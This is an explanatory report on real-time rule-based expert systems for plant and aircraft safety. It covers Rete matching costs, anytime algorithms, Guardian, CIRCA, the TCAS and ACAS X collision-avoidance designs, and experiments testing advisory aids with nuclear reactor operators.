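A guarantee has to cover the worst case, and Rete's worst case is bad. Forgy worked out that the number of stored matches can grow as *W*<sup>*C*</sup>, where *W* is the number of facts and *C* the number of conditions in a rule. With 50 facts, a rule with three conditions could produce up to 125,000 matches, and one with six conditions up to 15.6 billion. In the best case, the number of facts makes no difference. Adding rules is much less dangerous, since matching time grows at most in proportion to their number.

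How close a program comes to its worst case depends on the data. For example, a rule might look for three different hot pipes. If three pipes are hot, there are 6 ways to fill its conditions, counting each order separately. If more goes wrong in the plant and 40 pipes are hot, there are 59,280 ways, even though the rule and the computer are the same.

So a designer who must promise an answer by a deadline can either allow time for the worst case, which may be thousands of times longer than the typical one, or allow only for the typical case and have no guarantee. More processors don't help much. For a rule with three conditions, doubling the number of facts multiplies the worst-case time by eight, so eight processors sharing the work perfectly would only bring it back to what it was before.

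A program's total response time depends on how many cycles it runs as well as how long matching takes. One rule can add a fact that triggers a second rule, which can trigger a third, and nothing in the language limits the length of the chain. Cheng and Chen (2000), in *Response time analysis of OPS5 production systems*, studied both quantities and reported that finding a program's maximum response time in advance is in general undecidable, meaning that no procedure can do it for every program, although it may be possible for a particular one.

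Barachini and Theuretzbacher (1988) defended Rete in *The Challenge of Real-time Process Control*, arguing that an improved version would meet the demands of many real-time applications. At Alcatel in Austria, they had built a rule language called PAMELA and were using it for a program with hundreds of rules to monitor a railway station. On a standard test about a monkey looking for bananas, the fastest version of PAMELA ran twice as fast as OPS83, a related language, and the gap was wider when there were more partial matches to store.

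They have a point, because many real processes are slow enough for a good Rete program. But the tests were mostly puzzles, in which only the program's own rules change anything, so they did not show how the language handled a flood of outside data. They also measured running time on particular problems, which is a poor guide to the worst case. One of PAMELA's own improvements, for instance, saved time in the example given if about a tenth of the combinations passed a joining test, but lost time if half of them did.

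Researchers at Bell Labs wanted to limit matching time rather than speed up the algorithm, which they thought was the wrong aim. *Constant-Time Pattern Matching for Real-Time Production Systems* (1989) states that programs based on Rete cannot guarantee a response in a fixed, predictable time. It calls for constant time limits on portions of the matching, meaning limits that do not grow with the size of the problem. The idea came from psychologists' distinction between automatic processing, such as a practised driver's braking, and controlled processing, such as planning a route. A companion paper, *Automatic Versus Controlled Processing*, explains that the design therefore divides the matching between two networks.

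The limit applied to only parts of the matching, so somebody has to decide which conditions get the guarantee. For a reactor, these would presumably be the few that require action within seconds, and automatic protection already covers most of those. Rana, Prasad and colleagues (1996), in *Match algorithm for a real time expert system*, tackled all of the matching, with algorithms whose worst case grows much more slowly than Rete's.

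### What faster computers have changed

Laffey and colleagues listed twelve reasons why the expert-system tools of 1988 did not suit real-time work. The first was that the tools were too slow. Faster computers have since solved that problem for programs of the size people were building then. A modern processor carries out billions of simple operations a second, so it could check all 12.5 million combinations in about a second without storing anything. Rete is still in use, however, and Forgy's article is at the top of Apache KIE's *Papers*, the reading list for the current rule engine Drools.

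Most of the other entries described missing features. The tools had no link to a real-time clock, could not handle interrupts, did not run continuously and had trouble taking data from anything but a person at a keyboard. Programmers could add these features, and L\*STAR already had several.

Greater speed does not solve two of the listed problems. The tools could not guarantee a response time, and nobody had a method for verifying the tools or the rules they ran. The next section describes ways to guarantee a response time by accepting a rougher answer.

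Shields (1989), in *Software Technology to Support Real-Time Embedded Artificial Intelligence-Based Applications*, complained that developers kept building prototypes, finding them too slow for anything but toy problems, and concluding that they needed faster or parallel computers. He thought they should examine the algorithms instead. His own US Army-funded project produced nothing he considered worth continuing, so the paper is more useful for its criticism than for a solution.

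### Conclusions that go stale

A program that reasons about a changing plant can reach a correct conclusion that is out of date by the time somebody uses it. Suppose it infers from a hot drain pipe that coolant is escaping, and a minute later the crew stops the leak by closing the block valve. The conclusion stays in working memory until something removes it, and other rules can go on using it, perhaps to recommend more injection water.

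*Time-constrained reasoning and consistency maintenance for real-time knowledge-based systems* (1989) notes that many programs took data straight from plant sensors and were called real-time systems, yet had few features designed for a changing environment. One remedy it discusses is consistency maintenance. In its usual form, the program records which facts each conclusion rests on and withdraws the conclusion when one of those facts no longer holds. This gives the program extra work, especially when the facts are changing fastest.

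With a faster processor, a conclusion has less time to become outdated before it reaches the screen, but the crew still needs time to read and check it. With the reading and checking times from the earlier example, even instant advice would be two minutes old when the crew acted on it. L\*STAR could send its operators a message cancelling an earlier alert, which helps if they see it in time.

Shields raised the related objection that the tools kept no history, so they would keep repeating the same recommendation. An operator who had closed the block valve without effect would be advised to close it again.

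### Events that arrive in the middle of a cycle

Barachini and Theuretzbacher gave an example of what happens when new data interrupts the matching. A rule adds a fact that should produce 12 new matches. After the network has recorded 6 of them, an interrupt arrives with an instruction to delete that fact. The program removes the 6 matches it can find, then returns to what it was doing and records the other 6, even though the fact they depend on no longer exists.

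PAMELA prevented this by treating each change to the memory as indivisible. Anything that arrived during a change waited in a queue, in order of priority, until the change was complete. For alarms, it also had special rules called demons, which ran as soon as their conditions held, even if another rule was halfway through its actions. But a demon could delete a fact that the interrupted rule was about to use. The language included a way to check whether a fact had vanished or changed, but the programmer had to remember to use it.

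A faster computer finishes each change sooner, so fewer events arrive during a change. If the programmer has forgotten a check, the fault will show up less often, which also makes it harder to find in testing.

### Bad readings and missing ones

A rule-based program treats its inputs as true unless it has rules for checking them. A program wired to the misleading panel light at Three Mile Island could have recorded the relief valve as closed, in which case it would have made the same mistake as the crew, but sooner. To catch the error, someone would have had to write a rule for comparing the light with another instrument, such as the drain-pipe thermometer, and for deciding which to trust when they disagreed.

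The telescope's data had similar problems. Laffey and colleagues mention lost signals, noise and wrongly configured equipment. L\*STAR could smooth a noisy signal and analyze its trend over several seconds, so a single bad value did less harm. But waiting for several readings also makes a program slower to detect a real change.

If a reading is missing, the program may have to ask for it, as Nelson's REACTOR was meant to do. Three questions that each take 20 seconds to answer delay the advice by a minute, however fast the processor is, and they occupy the operator, who has the least time to spare. Le and Homeier wanted programs to take the raw data directly for this reason. That works where a sensor is wired to the program, but not for a noise in the pump room or a temperature recorder on a back panel that nobody has connected.

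### Situations for which nobody wrote a rule

In Forgy's description of the cycle, the program halts if no rule has its conditions satisfied. A monitoring program would more likely wait for new data, but the operator would still see an empty screen. That could mean that the plant is healthy or that it is doing something the program's authors never imagined. Adding a rule that reports unexplained readings would distinguish the two cases, but it wouldn't provide a remedy.

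An empty screen at least shows operators that the program has no advice. But a new situation often resembles an old one closely enough to satisfy a rule's conditions, and the program then gives the advice that suited the old one. For example, the rule to cut back injection when the pressurizer fills would have matched at Three Mile Island. The program can't detect that the rule's author had a different event in mind, because the conditions don't include the author's reasons.

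Adding rules covers more situations, and on modern computers the number of rules seldom makes a program too slow. But somebody has to think of each situation beforehand. Written procedures also leave some situations out, although a crew that reaches the end of a procedure can keep thinking about the plant. A rule-based program has nothing left to compute once no more rules match, and a faster processor only gets it to that point sooner.

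## Can a program be made to answer by a deadline?

The simplest improvement to a rule-based program is to make it deal with urgent events first. *Real-Time AI Systems*, by Dodhiawala, Sridharan and colleagues, describes a program, RT-1, that sorted events into channels by priority and worked on a lower channel only when the higher ones were empty. This sped up the response to urgent events but delayed the rest. But priorities don't limit how long a piece of reasoning takes once it has started.

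A program needs a different design to guarantee an answer by a deadline. It can keep a usable answer ready while it looks for a better one, leave urgent responses to a small component whose timing somebody has checked, or look up an answer that another computer calculated months earlier.

### Answers that improve with time

*An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) describes an imaginary robot beside a conveyor belt. Objects appear from behind a partition at irregular intervals, and the robot has to classify each one before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyses an object's image, the more likely it is to be right, but the time available varies with the number of objects and the speed of the belt.

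They proposed anytime algorithms for such problems. An anytime algorithm returns an answer whenever it is interrupted, and its answers improve predictably the longer it runs. Suspending and resuming it adds little overhead, so a computer can switch between several problems.

A performance profile shows how the quality of a program's answer depends on its running time. An ordinary program's profile is a single step, because the program gives no answer until it finishes. An anytime algorithm's profile typically rises quickly and then levels off.

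Programmers can measure a program's profile, meaning how the quality of its answers changes with running time, by running it many times. *A Survey of Research in Deliberative Real-Time Artificial Intelligence* (Garvey and Lesser, 1993) reproduces an example by Zilberstein, whose program looked for a short round trip through a set of cities. It began with a rough route, tried random changes and kept those that shortened the trip. After one second, the results were spread over five bands of quality, and the most common band held only 38 percent of them. The profile therefore predicts the average quality of the answers much better than the quality of any single answer.

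Some programs give better results with more time but must be given the deadline before they start. Garvey and Lesser call these contract algorithms, and one that is stopped early may return nothing. A programmer can avoid this by running the program repeatedly and doubling the time limit, for example from 1 second to 2, 4 and 8. If the program is interrupted just before the fifteenth second, the 8-second run is unfinished and the user gets the result of the 4-second run. With a known deadline, the program could have produced that result in 4 seconds, so the user has waited nearly four times as long as necessary. The ratio never exceeds four. This delay matters in a plant accident because the deadline often depends on the fault that the program is meant to identify.

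### When to stop computing

Even without a fixed deadline, delay usually does some harm. Eric Horvitz studied how a program should weigh that harm against the benefit of a better answer. The program should continue as long as the improvement from another second of computing outweighs the harm from the delay.

Suppose that the quality of an answer after *t* seconds is 1 − *e*<sup>−*t*/10</sup>. Zero stands for a default action that needs no computing, and 1 for the best possible answer. Each second of delay costs *k*, which here is a rate and not the checking time in the earlier inequality. The net value of stopping after *t* seconds is

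*V*(*t*) = 1 − *e*<sup>−*t*/10</sup> − *kt*

Quality rises at a rate of *e*<sup>−*t*/10</sup>/10 per second. The best time to stop is when this rate has fallen to *k*, at *t* = 10 ln(1/(10*k*)).

| Cost per second, *k* | Best stopping time | Quality | Cost of delay | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 23 s | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| 0.02 | 16 s | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 7 s | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
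| 0.1 or more | 0 s | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the improvement from computing never outweighs the harm from delay, even at the start, when quality rises fastest. The program should therefore recommend the default action at once.

If a person has to read and check the answer, this adds the same delay no matter when the program stops, so the best stopping time at *k* = 0.02 is still 16 seconds. But the net value of 0.48 falls to zero after about 24 more seconds, and the crew in the earlier example needed two minutes to read and check the advice. That crew would do better to take the default action without consulting the program.

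Horvitz also looked at what makes an unfinished result useful. Suppose a program is sorting a long list of alarms by urgency and has to stop halfway. Selection sort, which is slow on long lists, finds the most urgent alarm first, then the next most urgent, so the top of the list is already correct. Mergesort would finish the whole list sooner but might have no reliable partial result at that point.

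When several events need attention, the program also has to divide its time between them. Dean and Boddy's method starts at the last deadline and works backwards in small slices, giving each slice to the event whose answer would gain most from it. For example, suppose event A is due in 10 seconds and event B in 20, both with the profile above. Only B can use the last 10 seconds. A gets all of the first 10, because B's answer would gain less from more time. If B matters twice as much as A, B also gets about 3.5 of the first 10 seconds and A gets 6.5.

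This method assumes that the value of one response doesn't depend on the others. Dean and Boddy called relaxing that assumption problematic, and in a reactor it would often be false. For example, an operator who cuts back injection in response to a high water level also affects the cooling of the core.

An anytime algorithm therefore guarantees an answer at the deadline, but the answer may be poor. If the real fault is not among those the program considers, more time will only help it choose between wrong explanations, and a profile measured on familiar faults won't reveal the problem. Dean and Boddy pointed out that extra time can even make the answer worse if the readings the program started from become outdated.

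### Guardian, a patient monitor

Around 1990 Barbara Hayes-Roth of Stanford University and her colleagues used these ideas in Guardian, a prototype program for monitoring patients in intensive care. Its anytime diagnosis worked down a tree in which each point stood for a group of possible faults and had a treatment attached. The program started at the top, with every known fault and a default treatment, then used tests to move to smaller groups. Whenever time ran out, it recommended the treatment for the group it had reached.

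In an invented example, the top of the tree might cover everything that lowers a patient's blood oxygen, with "give more oxygen" as the treatment. A pressure reading might then narrow the group to blockages, which are treated by clearing the breathing tube. If the doctor needed an answer before that reading arrived, the program would still recommend giving more oxygen, which is reasonable. How good the early advice is depends on whether one treatment is tolerable for every fault in a large group.

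*A Framework for Building Real-Time Expert Systems*, Lee's proposal for NASA's space station, describes how Guardian paired a fast diagnosis with a slower one. The fast part used a network of probabilities and, when the deadline came, recommended the action attached to its current position. The slower part reasoned from a model of the patient. Lee noted that the fast part might recommend a conflicting action if given more time. By then the staff might have begun the first treatment, so revising a quick answer is only safe if the treatment is easy to reverse.

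Guardian also had to limit the time it spent deciding what to do next. Its standard control cycle listed every possible action, rated each one and chose the best, which took longer as the number of actions grew. Collinot and Hayes-Roth replaced it with a cycle that considered the most promising actions first and stopped when it found one that was good enough or ran out of time. Garvey and Lesser report that the new cycle was significantly faster in experiments, but that settling for an adequate action occasionally led to bad outcomes. This result is about the program's internal scheduling and doesn't show whether patients would have been better off.

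### Guaranteed reactions and a slower planner

Musliner, Durfee and Shin (1995) took a stricter approach in *World modeling for the dynamic construction of real-time control plans*, requiring the computer to prove that its reactions would be in time. They demonstrated their design, CIRCA, on a simulated robot arm that packs parts from a conveyor belt into a box. The arm fails if a part falls off the belt, or if it doesn't press a button within 30 seconds of an emergency light coming on.

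CIRCA separates acting from planning. One subsystem does nothing but cycle through a short list of reactions, while a planner and a scheduler separately prepare the next list. The planner can take as long as it needs because the current list keeps the arm safe in the meantime.

Each reaction is an if-then rule with time limits on its test and its action. One rule says that if the gripper holds a rectangular part, the arm places it in the box. The test takes at most 0.2 seconds and the action at most 2.5, and the rule has to run at least every 11.2 seconds. In the worst case, the gripper picks up a rectangular part just after a test. The arm then waits up to 11.2 seconds for the next test, and the test and action take up to 2.7 more, so the response takes at most 13.9 seconds.

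The planner checks that a list is safe as follows:

1. It starts from every state the world might be in and works out which states can follow. An outside event, such as the light coming on, can happen at any moment. A process that takes time, such as the 30 seconds before failure, has a known minimum duration.
2. Wherever the passage of time could lead to failure, it looks for an action that is certain to finish first. The interval between tests plus the worst-case time for the test and action must be less than the minimum time to failure.
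3. If no action is quick enough, it goes back and changes an earlier choice.
4. When no failure can be reached, the scheduler tries to fit all the reactions into a repeating cycle. If they don't fit, the planner has to revise the plan.

A sequence of actions has to share one time budget. Suppose the arm is carrying a part when the light comes on, so it has to halt, put the part on a table and press the button. If it halts within 8 seconds and gets rid of the part within another 9, it has 13 seconds left. Pressing the button takes at most 3.5 seconds in the simulation. If the test for that step takes 0.5, the two need 4 seconds together, and the program has to run the test more often than every 9 seconds. (The other times in this example are invented.)

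Checking every possible state can take a very long time, but the planner can skip states that its own choices have ruled out. In one version of the packing task, which had more than 5,100 states, the planner examined 330, and the finished plan confined the arm to 158.

The proof covers everything in the model, however unlikely, so the computer has to reserve time for worst cases that may never occur, although it can use the spare time for less important reactions. If there isn't enough time for all the vital reactions, CIRCA can detect this in advance and change the task, for example by slowing the conveyor. Musliner and colleagues thought reserving the time was worthwhile where failure is unacceptable.

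CIRCA also needs a safe way to wait while it plans. A mobile robot can stop, and the arm can stack unfamiliar parts on the table and halt the conveyor when the table is full. A reactor has fewer safe ways to wait because of its decay heat, but keeping the emergency injection running can be one of them.

If the model leaves out something that can happen, the planner may omit a necessary reaction and the proof will still succeed. The guarantee also assumes that actions work, that sensors can tell the relevant states apart, and that a reading stays true until the action based on it is finished. Musliner and colleagues gave the example of a program that checks that nobody is inside a building, then sets off explosives to demolish it. Someone could walk in between the check and the explosion. Sensors at the doors can't rule this out, but a ring of sensors several metres out can, because it can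 show that nobody is close enough to reach the building in the next few seconds.

It is hard to include a human adviser or operator in a control loop with a guaranteed response time, because the planner needs a worst-case time for every action and nobody can supply one for reading a message, believing it and acting on it. The simulator tests by Beare and colleagues gave times that 95 percent of crews should meet, but a proof would also have to cover the slowest crews.

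### An expert system that is fast enough

Airliners have for decades carried an advisory expert system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It operates mostly in the last minute before a possible collision. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes its design as a classical rule-based, expert-system approach. By 2007 more than 25,000 aircraft had it, according to *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007).

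TCAS first projects the paths of both aircraft in straight lines. If they will pass too close too soon, it calculates the effect of a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming the pilot takes five seconds to respond. It picks the direction that separates the aircraft more, then the gentlest manoeuvre that gives enough separation. Earlier simulations suggested that TCAS on one of the two aircraft reduces the risk of a collision by a factor of about eight.

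A rule-based adviser can be quick enough, even for an emergency that lasts less than a minute. Here it has only a few measured quantities and a few possible manoeuvres to consider. The advice is a spoken command such as "Climb, climb", and the five seconds give the crew time to respond but hardly any to check the instruments first. A reactor adviser would have had to deal with many more kinds of fault, and with a crew that expected to verify its advice.

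The rules were difficult to change, however. TCAS gave more unnecessary alerts as air traffic grew, but Katz and colleagues explain that any change to its logic could affect both the alert rate and the collision risk in ways that were hard to predict. Even small changes needed extensive analysis.

### Working out the answer beforehand

The successor, ACAS X, replaces most of these rules with a precomputed policy. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, described how its designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, which is a sequence of decisions with uncertain results. The model has four ingredients:

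- **States** describe the positions and speeds of the two aircraft. An adequate model may need as many as 10 million.
- **Actions** are the possible advisories, including no advisory.
- **Probabilities** say how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, which allows for uncertain movements by the aircraft.
- **Costs** are very high for a near collision and low for an alert. Reversing or strengthening an earlier advisory also has a cost.

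A computer then solves the model by dynamic programming, working backwards from the moment of possible collision. In the invented example below, two aircraft are at the same altitude. Each second, they have a 50 percent chance of drifting safely apart without an advisory and a 90 percent chance with a climb. The penalty is 1,000 for a collision and 10 for each second of climbing under an advisory.

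| Seconds left | Cost of no advisory | Cost of a climb | Entry in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% × 1,000 = 500 | 10 + 10% × 1,000 = 110 | Climb, 110 |
| 2 | 50% × 110 = 55 | 10 + 10% × 110 = 21 | Climb, 21 |
| 3 | 50% × 21 = 10.5 | 10 + 10% × 21 = 12.1 | No advisory, 10.5 |

Each row uses the best result from the row above, so the calculation covers everything that might happen later without listing every possible path. With three seconds left, waiting has a slightly lower penalty, because the danger may pass by itself and there is still time to climb if it doesn't. A designer who wants fewer unnecessary alerts can raise the penalty for them and recalculate the table.

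The real calculation took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer in 2012 and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system takes new measurements every second, estimates how likely each of several states is, and looks up the best advisory in the table. It doesn't search through possible futures, so its computing time stays short and predictable. Updating the system requires loading a new table but no changes to the code.

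Kochenderfer and colleagues also plotted the best advisories from a greatly simplified model. With fewer than five seconds left before a possible collision, the best action was not to alert. A likely reason is that a pilot who needs about that long to respond couldn't change the outcome, and the alert would still carry a penalty.

### What the table costs

The table needs an entry for every combination of values, so it grows exponentially with the number of quantities it describes, as *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) notes. If each quantity has ten possible values, seven quantities give 10 million combinations and nine give a billion. A table of this size is manageable for airliners, which receive only advice to climb, descend or level off. A nuclear plant has far too many independent quantities for a complete table.

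ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for large unmanned aircraft, also advises turns. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) puts its table for horizontal manoeuvres at hundreds of gigabytes. Keeping only a sample of the entries made the table 180 times smaller, but several gigabytes is still a lot for a drone's computers.

Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) reports that this cuts storage by a factor of 1,000 with comparable performance in simulation. But the neural network only approximates the table, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) discusses the danger that a wrong advisory could send an aircraft towards the intruder. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes storing the table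 as a diagram of yes-or-no questions with shared branches, which takes less space and gives exactly the same answers.

### How the designers tested it

Katz and colleagues estimate that jet airliners now have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours. Test flights can show that the equipment works, but collisions are so rare that no affordable number of flights could show that a new system reduces them. The developers of ACAS X therefore relied mainly on simulation. Kochenderfer and colleagues reported that tests with recorded radar data had shown a significant improvement in safety and operation, and they expected a first flight test in 2013. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a web page from a computing centre in Massachusetts, puts the total simulated flight time at billions of hours. International bodies have since accepted the system as a standard.

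Simulation is only as reliable as its assumptions about aircraft and pilots, and the policy depends on similar assumptions. Recorded radar data provide a partial check because they show what aircraft actually did. The data had already shown that pilots do not always behave as TCAS assumes, a weakness that contributed to the collision over Überlingen in 2002.

Optimisation doesn't remove this weakness if the model of the pilot is wrong. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer observed that earlier work had optimised the logic for a pilot who responds to every alert in the same way, and that safety can suffer when a real pilot responds differently. They extended the method to include the chance that a pilot doesn't comply as expected, so the table can recommend an action that allows for a slow or uncooperative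 pilot.

The table still returns an advisory for behaviour that nobody included in the model. The system looks up the listed states that best fit the measurements and gives the action that would be best if the model were right. The lookup takes no longer than usual, and the pilot hears the same kind of command as in an encounter the designers foresaw.

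## Did advice help reactor operators in experiments?

Finding out what operators do with advice takes an experiment, because arithmetic can only show when the advice should save time. In the early 1980s the NRC paid the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory to investigate. Nelson's colleagues there tested only REACTOR's response tree, the part that recommends an action.

### How a response tree picks a path

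A reactor usually has several ways of getting water to its core, and a response tree is a diagram of them. In the invented example below, a crew has four possible paths, listed in order of preference.

| Order | Path | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tank, pump 1, line 1 | Pump 1 has no electricity |
| 2 | Tank, pump 2, line 2 | A valve in line 2 is stuck shut |
| 3 | Tank, pump 2, connecting pipe, line 1 | Everything works |
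| 4 | Fire main, hose connection, line 1 | Everything works, but the water is dirty |

A simple version of the program would work like this:

1. It reads the instruments and marks each component as working or failed.
2. It also marks as failed anything that depends on a failed support system. Pump 1 may be in perfect order, but it can't run without electricity.
3. It strikes out every path that contains a failed component.
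4. It recommends the first path that is left, here the third, and shows which pumps and valves to set.

A crew without the program might try pump 1, find that it doesn't work, start pump 2, see no flow and only then think of the connecting pipe. The draft standard allowed 45 seconds for each manipulation, so the two failed attempts would take a minute and a half.

The program can work without the cause of the core's water shortage, but it needs the state of every valve. If a panel light wrongly shows the valve in line 2 as open, the program recommends the second path.

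*Experimental evaluation of an expert system for nuclear reactor operators*, a conference paper, describes a prototype that took its data from a simulated reactor, used colour screens and was controlled through a transparent touch panel. The operator therefore had to operate the expert system as well as the plant.

### Two experiments in Idaho

The first experiment took place in 1983 with 28 reactor operators. Each had to line up a piping system to inject coolant and stop a temperature rise in the simulated reactor, and the researchers compared performance with and without an aid, the response tree. *Response tree evaluation* reports that the operators who had the aid did no better. The researchers thought the lessons about designing and testing such aids mattered more than the result.

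An experiment of this size could easily miss a modest benefit. Suppose that 14 operators work with an aid and 14 without, and that unaided operators take six minutes on average, with a standard deviation of two. The aid would have to save more than two minutes to have an 80 percent chance of producing a statistically significant result at the usual 5 percent level. An aid that saved 40 seconds, like the one in the earlier calculation, would go undetected more than four times in five. Having every operator work both with and without the aid makes the comparison more sensitive, but what they learn on the first attempt can affect the second.

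So the result counts against a large benefit from the response tree, though it doesn't prove that the tree was useless. Nelson's argument would lead one to expect a large benefit, because the tree was designed for exactly this job of lining up pipes around failed parts. The operators may already have known the piping well enough to find a path themselves, or the tree may have saved them some thinking time that they then spent reading the screen.

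The laboratory then built an enhanced version, the automated response tree system, and tested it with trained reactor operators in a second controlled experiment. The 1985 report on that experiment, also called *Response tree evaluation*, compares the results of the two experiments. But the laboratory's published summaries don't give the outcome of the second, so it can't be counted here as evidence for or against the aid.

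*Response trees and expert systems for nuclear reactor operations*, an overview from the same project, generalized from experience with the tree to expert systems. That is a large generalization, because a response tree deals with one job whose parts are all known beforehand, while a diagnostic program has to choose among many possible explanations, and its designers may have left some out.

### An extra display that made operators worse

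The same laboratory tested the safety parameter display, the screen of vital readings that the NRC had by then required of American plants. In *Interactive Simulator Evaluation for CRT-Generated Displays* (CRT means cathode ray tube, the screen of the time), Blackman and Gilmore (1984) mainly wanted a good method for comparing displays. They and their colleagues had already tried four cheaper or simpler methods. In the first, operators looked at a display for 1 or 10 milliseconds and had to pick out the abnormal reading. In the second, operators filled in a rating scale, and in the third, evaluators worked through a 93-item checklist. The fourth asked operators to detect and identify simulated faults but gave them no controls, whereas the 1984 study let them run the simulated plant.

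The 20 subjects were current or former operators of the Loss-of-Fluid Test reactor, a research reactor in Idaho. All had served on nuclear plants in the US Navy, and they averaged about nine years' experience. Each operated a simulated reactor from a touch-screen control panel. One group had only this panel, while the other four groups also had a second screen with a safety display, drawn as a star, bars, meters or a map of pressure against temperature.

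Every participant first took a self-paced course on a personal computer covering the control panel and the one display they would use. They then dealt with six faults in random order, including a broken steam generator tube, a loss of feedwater and a stuck-open valve. They had up to 30 minutes for each fault, could consult the operating manuals and had to say aloud what they were doing and why.

The researchers measured performance in three ways:

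- how far important quantities, such as the coolant temperature, strayed from their limits;
- what percentage of the time those quantities were outside the limits;
- how good the operator's actions were, which a scorer judged against a diagram of the ways to bring that fault under control.

Operators did better with the control panel alone. Blackman and Gilmore reported that all their results pointed this way, though these results included "trend data", which presumably means that some differences were too small to be statistically significant.

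The experimenters asked readers to treat the finding with caution. Their control panel put all the controls and readings needed for these six faults on one well-organised screen, which no real control room did, so it was already a kind of safety display. The experiment therefore tested whether a second safety display helps someone who already has a good one. A first such display might still help a great deal in a room with hundreds of meters spread over several panels. The groups were also tiny, with about four operators each, so one unusually good operator in the panel-only group could have shifted the comparison.

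Blackman and Gilmore could not say why the second screen did harm. They suggested that operators had to divide their attention between the displays, that they had too little experience with the safety display, or that the task itself was responsible. A sample log in their report makes the first explanation plausible. One operator took 12 actions in 6 minutes 21 seconds, or about one every 35 seconds, and several involved typing numbers on a keypad. At that pace, studying another screen for 30 seconds would take up most of the time between actions.

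They concluded that a safety display needs a thorough operational test before anyone relies on it. The checklist of features and the rating scale for operators' opinions could not have replaced that test, because a display can do well on both and still slow people down.

### A program that improved diagnosis

The clearest success came from a test in spring 1991 at the Halden Reactor Project, an international laboratory in Norway. The test used a full simulator of a pressurised water reactor and a rule-based program called DISKET, developed by the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute. DISKET stores the characteristic changes that each kind of fault causes in the plant's readings and compares them with the current readings to find a match. According to *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System*, operators who had DISKET produced better diagnoses than those without it.

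DISKET's users also searched more directly and narrowly, while the others looked at more of the plant with less focus. A narrow search is efficient if the program has the fault stored, but if it doesn't, the users may never look at the instrument that would have shown them their mistake.

Some invented numbers show how this could affect an experiment. Suppose unaided crews correctly diagnose 75 percent of all faults. With the program, they correctly diagnose 95 percent of the faults it knows but only 20 percent of the others, because it misleads them. If the program knows 90 percent of the faults that occur, crews using it are right 87.5 percent of the time. They do better with the program than without it as long as it knows more than about 73 percent of the faults that occur. But a researcher who tested only faults the program knows would report 95 percent against 75, and would miss the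 drop to 20 percent on other faults.

The 20 percent figure is the relevant one for the accident at Three Mile Island, because the crew there searched too narrowly even without advice from a program.

### Why one aid helped and others did not

The obvious difference is that DISKET advised operators on diagnosis and the response tree advised them on action. This fits the simulator exercises of Beare and colleagues, in which operators were slow when they had to look for a cause and quick when the response was well known. An aid can therefore save more time on diagnosis.

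But the researchers also measured different things. At Halden they scored the quality of the diagnosis, which the program supplies. In Idaho the operators had to get coolant flowing and bring a temperature under control. A crew can diagnose a fault correctly but act too late, or respond well without knowing what the fault is. To compare the two aids fairly, researchers would have to give both to similar crews facing the same faults and measure what happened to the plant.

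The interface may explain the results as much as the kind of advice does. The display study gives some support to this, because operators did worse with its extra screens even though these gave no advice. A response tree on a separate touch screen would have made a similar demand on their attention. The effect of lack of practice is harder to judge. Many of Blackman and Gilmore's subjects had probably seen the safety displays before, because the earlier experiments used the same formats and the researchers brought back as many of those participants as they could. But a few experiments give less practice than daily use, and a crew that had used the same display on every shift for a year might have done better with it than without it.

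The experiments give very little evidence on whether advice is too slow. All of them compared operators with and without an aid. To measure the effect of time pressure, a researcher would have to give crews the same aid for fast and slow versions of the same fault, then find how fast the fault had to be before the aid stopped being useful. Blackman and Gilmore used six different faults, but set a 30-minute limit for each.

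Such experiments are difficult to run. Human-factors researchers at the NRC explain that operators in a realistic scenario can succeed by many paths, so two good crews may soon be dealing with different situations. The researchers therefore had one of their own collaborators serve as the crew's senior reactor operator. This keeps the crews on comparable paths, but it also removes some of their freedom to make mistakes, which a test of advice needs to preserve.

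### What the plants installed

Uhrig (1989), in *Use of Expert Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, cited a survey by Bernard and Washio that had found 287 expert systems for the electric power industry, half in the United States and a quarter in Japan. About 44 percent were for decision support, real-time diagnosis or control, the categories closest to an operator's work. But many of the 287 were still proposals or prototypes. Uhrig reported that most of the systems in operation, particularly in the United States, worked outside the control room or served people other than the reactor operators. They planned refuelling and maintenance shutdowns, checked compliance with the operating licence, looked for fuel leaks, advised welders and trained staff.

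These are some of the programs he described:

| Program | Place | Task | State in 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEO | Fast Flux Test Reactor, Hanford | List the moves needed to refuel the core | Developed |
| CRAW | Fast Flux Test Reactor, Hanford | Diagnose failed fuel cladding | Developed, to stand in for an absent expert |
| REALM | Indian Point 2, New York | Classify an emergency into one of four official levels | Tried in parallel with normal operation, and in training |
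| Diagnosis of Multiple Alarms | Savannah River | Recognise patterns in 235 alarms and name the procedure to follow | In use for several years |
| Emergency procedure tracker | Kuosheng, Taiwan | Recommend the next steps in the emergency procedures | Under test at the plant |

CLEO, short for "Clone of Leo" after the expert whose knowledge it copied, produced a list of refuelling moves in under 30 seconds. Conventional methods took days or weeks, so an engineer could spend an afternoon checking the list and still finish days earlier. In an emergency, the program can save less time, and the operator has less time to check its advice. Expert systems were therefore easiest to benefit from in work that didn't have to be done within minutes.

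The Kuosheng tracker was much closer to what the designers of 1982 had wanted. It held the emergency procedures as about 250 rules, ran on the same computer as the safety display and took its data directly from the plant, so operators didn't have to type anything in. It could evaluate all its rules in less than a second and recommend steps within seconds of a change in the readings. By then, at least for a program of this size, reading and checking the advice took longer than computing it. The tracker could explain its conclusions to an operator who had time to look.

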